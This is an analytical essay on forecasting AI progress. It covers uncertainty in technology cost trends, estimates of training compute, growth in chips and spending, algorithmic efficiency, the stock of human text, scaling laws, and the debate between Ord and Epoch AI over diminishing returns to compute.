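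In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and had apparently not read his book. He also maintains that software improves exponentially along with hardware, but that is a separate claim, which needs evidence other than a graph of chip prices. The slow progress of brain science has mattered less than Allen expected, because AI developers have achieved a lot without a detailed understanding of the brain. But even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, chip prices alone would not have been enough to predict it.

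Nordhaus warns that the growth of computing power brought no matching growth in welfare. As computation became cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable things, so the value of an additional computation probably fell about as fast as its price. Coyle and Hampton note that productivity growth has slowed in many countries since the mid-2000s, when the cost of computation was still falling fast.

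### How far ahead a trend can be projected

Even forecasting only the price of chips requires knowing how long such trends last. Farmer and Lafond tested this by using the data up to each year in their records to forecast later years, then comparing the forecasts with what happened.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount μ, which is negative if the technology is improving, plus a random shock n. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage makes chips 20 per cent more expensive than expected this year, the model's forecast for every later year is also 20 per cent higher. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms assumes instead that the cost will return to the old line, which makes long-range forecasts look more certain than they are.

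To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ from the last m yearly changes and extend it. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the average squared error is roughly

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ. It grows with the square of the forecast horizon, so it exceeds the first once the horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

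Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for the 53 improving technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The reason is that shocks come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to precede another. They added a parameter θ for this and got the best match with θ = 0.63. The variance of the forecast becomes

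s² = K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

Take the transistor, for which they have 38 years of costs, and so 37 yearly changes. The logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with K = 0.24. For a forecast ten years beyond the end of the series:

s² = 0.0576 / 1.397 × (2.62 × 12.7 − 1.26) ≈ 1.32

The standard deviation s is therefore 1.15. The central forecast is that the logarithm falls by 10 × 0.50 = 5, so the cost falls by a factor of e⁵, or 148. A 95 per cent interval extends two standard deviations, or 2.3, on either side. Since e^2.3 is about 10, the forecast is a 148-fold fall, give or take a factor of ten. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

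| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.01- to 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7- to 55-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 15- to 1,480-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590- to 820,000-fold |

At ten years, the interval covers halving times from just under one year to 2.6 years. Transistors will almost certainly get cheaper, but how much cheaper is very uncertain, even though this is one of the longest and steadiest series in the collection.

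The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger still. Farmer and Lafond left out the 13 technologies that didn't improve significantly, which they identified from the complete records, including the years they were forecasting. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. There are also signs that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years. Their data include sudden breaks like the one in clock rates, but they argue that such breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. The errors they measured already include these breaks.

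Another popular rule, Wright's law, ties the fall in cost to the total number of units produced, rather than to time as Moore's law does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one rule's forecasts are far off, the other's usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Short records make forecast errors much larger. Moore projected eleven years ahead from five points, so his accuracy must be partly luck. Epoch AI's series on AI chips covers twelve quarters, which gives eleven quarterly changes (m = 11). For a forecast ten years ahead (τ = 40 quarters), the first term of the simple formula is 40 and the second is 145. Almost four-fifths of the expected squared error would come from uncertainty about the present growth rate rather than from future shocks to the chip industry.

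## The growth of computing, data and efficiency in AI training

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this growth, and most of the rest comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. Developers have also learned to reach the same performance with less compute, and they have trained their models on a growing share of everything people have written.

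### How researchers estimate training compute

Developers often don't disclose how much computing a model took, so researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two main methods. The first counts operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Working out how to adjust them takes about twice as many operations again, which gives

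training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The original transformer of 2017, the design behind most of today's language models, had 213 million parameters. Its training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 operations, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. The formula's figure is higher mainly because the model looks up some of its parameters in a table instead of multiplying by them.

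The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. In large training runs it is usually 30 to 50 per cent, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, that makes

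2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 operations

For some closed models neither method works, so Epoch AI infers the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It advises leaving these estimates out of studies of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. The 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

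### Checking the fivefold trend

The usual estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 training operations. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, equivalent to doubling about every six months or growing about fourfold a year. This rate is at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold a year.

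Two models can't establish the trend, however. If the GPT-4 estimate were wrong by a factor of 31, the true change could be anything from a slight decrease to almost ten doublings. Epoch AI fits its line through many models, so independent errors largely cancel out. An error that all the estimates share, such as assuming too high a utilisation, moves the whole line without changing its slope. In 2022 Epoch AI found growth of about fourfold a year since 2010, and it later found four- to fivefold growth a year whether it looked at all notable models, the largest ones, language models or individual leading companies.

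A single generation of models can still break the trend. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue that pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even GPT-4.5.

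The reason is a change in how developers divide computing between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses, and since late 2024 this has included training it to reason step by step. Pre-training used to take a hundred times as much computing as post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller training run, and competition left it little time to apply the new methods to a larger one.

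Epoch AI also found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals. The training figures also exclude compute used for experiments. Based on press reports and projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its final training run probably shrank.

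Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6, partly because post-training was expanding so fast that it would soon cost as much as pre-training, and scaling it further would no longer be cheap. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the forecast remains unconfirmed because Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which is partly out of date, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

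### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three parts. The doubling times follow from its yearly growth factors.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 2.0 years |
| More chips per run | 1.69-fold | 16 months |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 20 months |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17-fold | 6 months |

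The three parts multiply to 3.6, a little less than the direct measurement, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. Chips have become faster at about the pace of Moore's law, so training compute would have doubled every two years if developers had kept using the same number of chips for the same length of time. The other three-quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from using more chips and running them for longer, which costs money.

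If training compute grows fivefold a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 / 1.49). Epoch AI's own figure for this growth is 3.5. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They spread the price of the chips over the chips' working life and included energy and staff. Even at that rate, the cost of the largest runs doubles in under ten months.

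Spending can't grow like this for long. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent publications, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure, equivalent to close to $40 billion a year, includes running models for customers as well as training them. Epoch AI puts the growth at fourfold a year. If that continued, within five years Anthropic would be spending more each year than the present annual output of the United States economy, roughly $30 trillion.

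Longer runs will probably stop contributing even sooner. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, g is ln(1.49 × 3), or about 1.5, and the best length is eight months. Using a more detailed model of this trade-off, Epoch AI suggests that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. If runs stopped getting longer, the 4.17-fold growth in the table would fall to 2.7-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from six months to eight.

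*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, their hardware cost 1.9-fold and their power use twofold. That performance growth is close to the 2.4-fold in the table for faster chips and more chips combined. The largest supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. If these trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts. The paper considers the chips and money likely to be available but treats power as the constraint, which developers might get around by spreading a training run over several sites.

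So far, power has kept up. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts would have brought the largest site to a little over 900 megawatts by late 2026, and Epoch AI describes today's largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026. Developers can't do much to speed this up before 2028, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

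But a single training run needs only part of a site's capacity. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month. By the estimates above, Grok 4 took as much computing as 25 such runs, so that data centre could have trained it in a little over a month. For a while, developers can therefore increase training compute faster than capacity grows by giving one run a larger share of a site for longer, though this would leave less computing for experiments and customers.

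### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, as the fixed level. By 2019 developers could match it with 1/44 of the computing AlexNet had needed, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing required halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

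Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure with a different method. They combined many benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much additional computing raises capability, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. They then calculated how fast b rose among the leading models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k), which is about six when Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168.

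Small differences in k change the efficiency estimate greatly, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. A lower k means that extra computing adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. Meta's three families of Llama models gave k values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and yearly efficiency gains of about 5-, 4- and 20-fold. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1- to 50-fold a year, where 1-fold means no progress.

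MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how fast the computing needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI, including how soon other developers can cheaply reproduce a dangerous capability. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the study tracked the least computing anyone had used to reach that score. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold.

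The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two or three models. A critic commenting on the full version of the post argued that Grok 3 distorted the result. According to the critic, xAI had used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model at that level looked like a huge advance. When the author removed Grok 3 and another disputed model, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The median is therefore the safer figure, though it may still be too high, since later developers are more likely to have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Training compute also excludes the extra computing that reasoning models do each time someone uses them.

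| Estimate | What it follows | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. A developer who follows knows that the goal is achievable and can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. This saving depends on someone having already trained the teacher. Epoch AI also argues, in a newsletter that reviews these estimates, that better data account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Its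 best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

A more basic objection is that efficiency may not improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

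The missing gains seem to appear only in large models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the experiments showed a 6.3-fold advantage at 10^15 operations and a 26-fold one at 3 × 10^16. The advantage therefore rises roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If developers increase compute 4.1-fold a year, the measured gain over the LSTM grows by

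4.1^0.42 ≈ 1.8-fold a year

without anybody inventing anything. Someone who took the transformer as the baseline would measure no progress over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct (again on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers and to a better balance between model size and data. They had to extrapolate from very small models to ones with at least 100,000 times as much training compute, so the percentage is uncertain. But the experiments do show that the advantage depends on scale, at least for small models.

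Forecasters often multiply the growth in training compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles about every three months. This calculation treats the two factors as independent. If part of the efficiency gain comes from scale, a slowdown in spending would slow the growth of both.

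### The stock of human writing

Text is the most direct link between accumulated human knowledge and AI. Developers currently increase the numbers of parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Since training compute is proportional to the product of the two, the number of tokens grows as the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the training set grows about 2.2-fold a year and doubles about every ten months, compared with about every 14 years for the scientific literature.

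Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, a common size at the time, would have to grow 20-fold to reach that limit, which takes 4.3 doublings, or a little under four years. If the stock grew by 5 per cent a year, it would last only about three months longer.

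Training sets have grown rapidly because developers started with a small part of a large stock of human text and have used more of it each year. This growth therefore does not show that human knowledge is growing rapidly. Once developers have used the whole stock, the human text available to them can grow only as fast as people write.

That limit applies to human text, which developers already supplement. They filter and rewrite web pages, generate synthetic text with existing models, and build practice environments in which a program checks whether a model has solved a task. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such environments, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Epoch AI listed shortages of good text and of practice environments only as possible obstacles to larger training runs in its analysis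 of GPT-5. Synthetic data also make training compute harder to measure, because it is unclear whether the computing that a larger model used to write the text should count towards the smaller model trained on it.

### Cheaper performance and more expensive frontier models

The price users pay for a given level of performance has fallen even faster than one might expect from these efficiency estimates. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model that reaches a fixed benchmark score has dropped between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. This means the price halves about every four months in the slowest case and every five weeks in the fastest. Cheaper chips account for little of this, because they lower the price only 1.49-fold a year. Even in the slowest case, a sixfold annual fall remains to be explained. Smaller models, better software and competition between sellers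 can all contribute.

Chips have also become better suited to running models than their raw speed suggests. According to an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A low price per token doesn't always make a task cheap, because reasoning models may generate many more tokens to complete it.

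The largest training runs still keep getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a record run a year later would cost $1.75 billion. If efficiency improves tenfold in that year and chips become 1.49 times as cost-effective, matching Grok 4 would cost about $34 million. In this example, the leading developers pay about fifty times as much as developers who match the older model. The benefit they get depends on how much the additional computing improves performance.

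## How much performance a doubling of computing buys

Developers use scaling laws to estimate what additional computing will gain them. A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts a model's error from its training compute, its size or the amount of data it learns from. For training compute the usual form is

L = E + aC^(−α)

where C is the training compute and L the prediction error. To measure L, researchers run the model on text that was not in its training data. At each token they note the probability p that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and they average −ln p over the whole text. E is the part of the error that no amount of computing can remove, since even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will pick. The constant a sets the size of the removable part, and α determines how fast it falls.

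Each doubling of C multiplies the removable error by 2^(−α). With α = 0.05 this is 0.966, so a doubling removes about 3.4 per cent of the removable error, and a tenfold increase removes 11 per cent. To halve it, a developer has to multiply the compute by

2^(1/α) = 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

Even with training compute doubling every five months, that would take more than eight years.

### How the laws have changed

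The value of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They found that error fell as a power of model size, of data and of compute, and that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the exponents were about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to train very large models on relatively little data and to stop well before the error levelled off.

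Hoffmann and colleagues reversed that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training over 400 models, they concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla using the same compute as the existing Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, so many developers had been getting less from their computing than they could have.

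Later work has questioned how precise and general scaling laws are. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partially reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data and challenged their confidence intervals. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the form of the equation and its constants may depend on the model's design and the range of sizes tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

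The value of α also depends on the assumed floor, E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their compute trend without a floor, and over the range of their chart the error fell from 6 to 3 as compute rose a millionfold. If the floor was really 2, the removable error fell from 4 to 1, which is two halvings instead of one. Each halving then took only a thousandfold increase in compute, and α would be 0.1. Halfway along the chart the two curves differ by about 6 per cent, which is easy to miss. The equation with α = 0.05 does imply that halving the removable error takes a millionfold increase in compute, but it is much less certain that this is true of language models.

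### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Few users care about prediction error as such. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines performance that matters to people in five fields with records of both results and computing power. It uses Elo ratings for chess and Go, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent. It uses the average error of the US weather service's temperature forecasts for weather, and a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the real one for protein folding. The measure for oil is the share of successful wells among BP's offshore exploratory wells, adjusted for the trend over time.

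The table gives their estimates of the gain from a tenfold increase in computing. The gain from a doubling is about 30 per cent as large (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30).

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 0.10 °F | 94% |
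| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, computing power grew exponentially, by between 38 and 145 per cent a year, while performance rose roughly in a straight line. Computing power for chess grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At 242 Elo points per order of magnitude, that should have added 34 points a year, and the programs gained about 38. In weather forecasting, 45 years of growth at 0.18 orders of magnitude a year should have cut the error by 2.7 °F, and between 1972 and 2017 it fell from 5.8 to 3.0 °F. This linear trend can't continue for ever, because nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the error to zero.

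The protein and oil results are much weaker. Thompson and colleagues searched around 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. They dropped three of the four oil companies they had meant to study because the data were too few or unreliable. For the remaining company, BP, they estimate that drilling with a fixed amount of computing gets harder by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells run out. BP's computing grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, which added only 10 points, so by these figures its success rate would have fallen. The estimate of 43 points per tenfold increase in computing depends on separating two large, opposite trends, and a small error in one would change the other considerably.

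Computing power and programming methods both improved year after year, so a regression on computing power also credits it with some of what better methods achieved. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have tested the effect directly. The weather service, for example, runs a forecast for longer than it normally could and checks whether the result improves. IBM's Deep Blue team, planning the machine that would play the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the table. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Better methods must therefore have contributed a lot, so computing's 88 per cent share is probably too high.

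### Ord's argument that returns diminish steeply

Ord thinks patterns like these reflect badly on the methods. In his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much training compute as the model before. He writes that in most activities, needing such increases to get visible progress would be proof that things were going badly. He defines accuracy as 1/L. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the compute required then rises as the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. Ord summarizes the laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

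Ord's definition of accuracy makes the returns look smaller than some other definitions would. Since L is an average of −ln p, an error of 6 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−6), or 0.25 per cent, while an error of 3 means a probability of 5 per cent. The millionfold increase in compute that doubles accuracy by Ord's definition therefore makes the correct token twenty times as probable. Returns still diminish steeply by this measure.

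Ord adds that Hoffmann and colleagues' curve bends on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and concludes that returns are even worse than Kaplan's law implies. A floor alone would produce this bend, because if E is above zero, L flattens as it approaches E even when the removable error keeps falling by 3.4 per cent with each doubling.

One reply is that a small fall in error can carry a system past a threshold of usefulness. The forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that logarithmic returns would matter less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though its author is not sure whether such thresholds exist. In chess, the threshold was the strength of the best human player. Programs improved by a steady 38 Elo points a year for decades and passed it in the 1990s. But the reply helps with forecasting only if somebody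 can say where the threshold is, since gains that stop just short of it may be of very little use.

Ord accepts a version of this reply. He agrees that a model's financial value may grow much faster than its technical scores, and that a system able to replace much human labour would justify enormous costs. OpenAI has gone further and published charts in which its computing and revenue both triple every year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord doubts that the computing caused the revenue and thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much computing OpenAI could afford. Two curves over a few years aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

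The other main reply is that better methods get more out of each unit of compute. Ord answers that they lower only the constant a and leave the exponent unchanged, so error still falls just as slowly with each doubling. This is true of progress per unit of computing, but the constant matters a great deal for progress over time because it keeps falling. With α = 0.05 and training compute growing fivefold a year, halving the removable error takes 8.6 years. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the time falls to 5.1 years.

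Better methods sometimes change the exponent. In small-model experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute, so its error fell faster than the LSTM's with each doubling.

An older forecast shows how much methods can matter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the share of its programs that worked from about 65 to 75 per cent. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to about 80 per cent, and $1 trillion to only 90. By the time CSET published the forecast, people had already beaten those figures by using existing models more cleverly.

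### Computing for reasoning

In late 2024, developers introduced training in step-by-step reasoning that uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can also use more computing when the model answers a question, since a model that writes out more steps before answering usually does better.

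*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the two using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The charts show scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students.

| What increased | Increase in computing | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning while answering, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
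| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | about 17 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | about 16 |

Each tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase at answer time, so it takes 10,000 times the computing to match the gain from 100 times at answer time. Ord found about the same answer-time slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. The straight lines are presumably the middle of an S-curve, since a score can't exceed 100 per cent.

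Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of long answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes 82, 63 and 92 per cent of the improvement on three benchmarks to longer reasoning, and the rest to better reasoning at the same length.

Those early gains required little extra spending on training. If pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.10, or by 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord therefore expected reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps after GPT-5 before the cheap gains ended. Developers would then have to rely on longer answers, which raise the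 cost of every use.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), calls the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. It objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axes, which is only partly fair, because Ord also reproduces a version with relative numbers. But there are few curves, and all the training curves come from one company. The reply also cites an experiment in which one method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in computing as another. If the method can change the slope that much, the 10,000-fold figure may describe OpenAI's early methods rather than reinforcement learning in general. However, the experiment used far less computing than o1, so the better slope may not hold at full scale.

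### Whether the cost burden persists

The more important part of the dispute is about cost. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that long answers are expensive, but argues that the expense is temporary. It points out that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend, very roughly, at a five- to tenfold fall per year.

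Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. But they warn that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models.

If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a constant budget buys roughly the equivalent of 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude more reasoning each year. At 30 points per order of magnitude, that is worth 21 to 30 points a year on a test like AIME, until the score nears its ceiling. Falling costs may not combine with longer answers this neatly, and Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind some of the savings. But the calculation shows why Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. The cost of any given capability falls quickly for people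 who need nothing better, while people who always want the best available model keep paying for the longest answers. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing to widen the gap between these two groups.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether higher spending per task is a burden, since people also take longer on larger tasks. Suppose an AI system does a one-hour job for $10 and an eight-hour job for $80, and a human would charge $100 an hour. The AI system's cost per task has risen eightfold but is still a tenth of the human's. Costs become a problem only when they rise as a share of what a person would charge. Redwood Research suspects that spending a larger share did not drive most of the progress in 2025, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

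In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for data on whether costs rise faster than task length. He later described what he found in METR's limited figures as weak evidence of a noisy trend. The question is still open, and METR or the developers could settle it by publishing the cost of each task.

Longer answers may also run into a technical limit. A model can attend to a limited number of tokens at once (one million for GPT-5.6 Sol), and beyond that it has to work from a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning. Ord guesses that the returns to further reasoning weaken at that point. Developers can divide the work among several copies of a model, but this also uses more computing. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Anthropic's multi-agent research system uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

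In February 2026, Ord expected the contribution of additional computing to AI progress to fall by about half, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027 on. He acknowledged that a new way of using computing might appear in time to prevent this.

### The same improvement on three scales

How large the gains look depends on the scale. Thompson and colleagues give the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3547, 665 points above the highest any human has reached. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing adds another 242 rating points. Under the Elo formula, a program with a lead of d rating points should score 10^(d/400) game points for each one its human opponent scores, and that ratio gives its expected share of all game points.

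| Computing | Lead in Elo points | Points scored per point conceded | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 665 | 46 | 97.9% |
| 10 times as much | 907 | 185 | 99.5% |
| 100 times as much | 1,149 | 746 | 99.9% |

Human and computer ratings come from separate pools of players, so the starting lead is approximate. But if computing grows exponentially, the lead grows linearly, the ratio of points grows exponentially, and the expected share hardly changes. Similarly, when 100 times the computing raised the AIME score of OpenAI's o1 from 20 to 80 per cent, its ratio of right to wrong answers rose sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. That is fourfold for each tenfold increase in computing, the same as in chess. Another hundredfold increase could continue this trend exactly, with o1 getting 64 problems right for each one it got wrong, but the gain would look disappointing in percentage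 points because only 20 are left.

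## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

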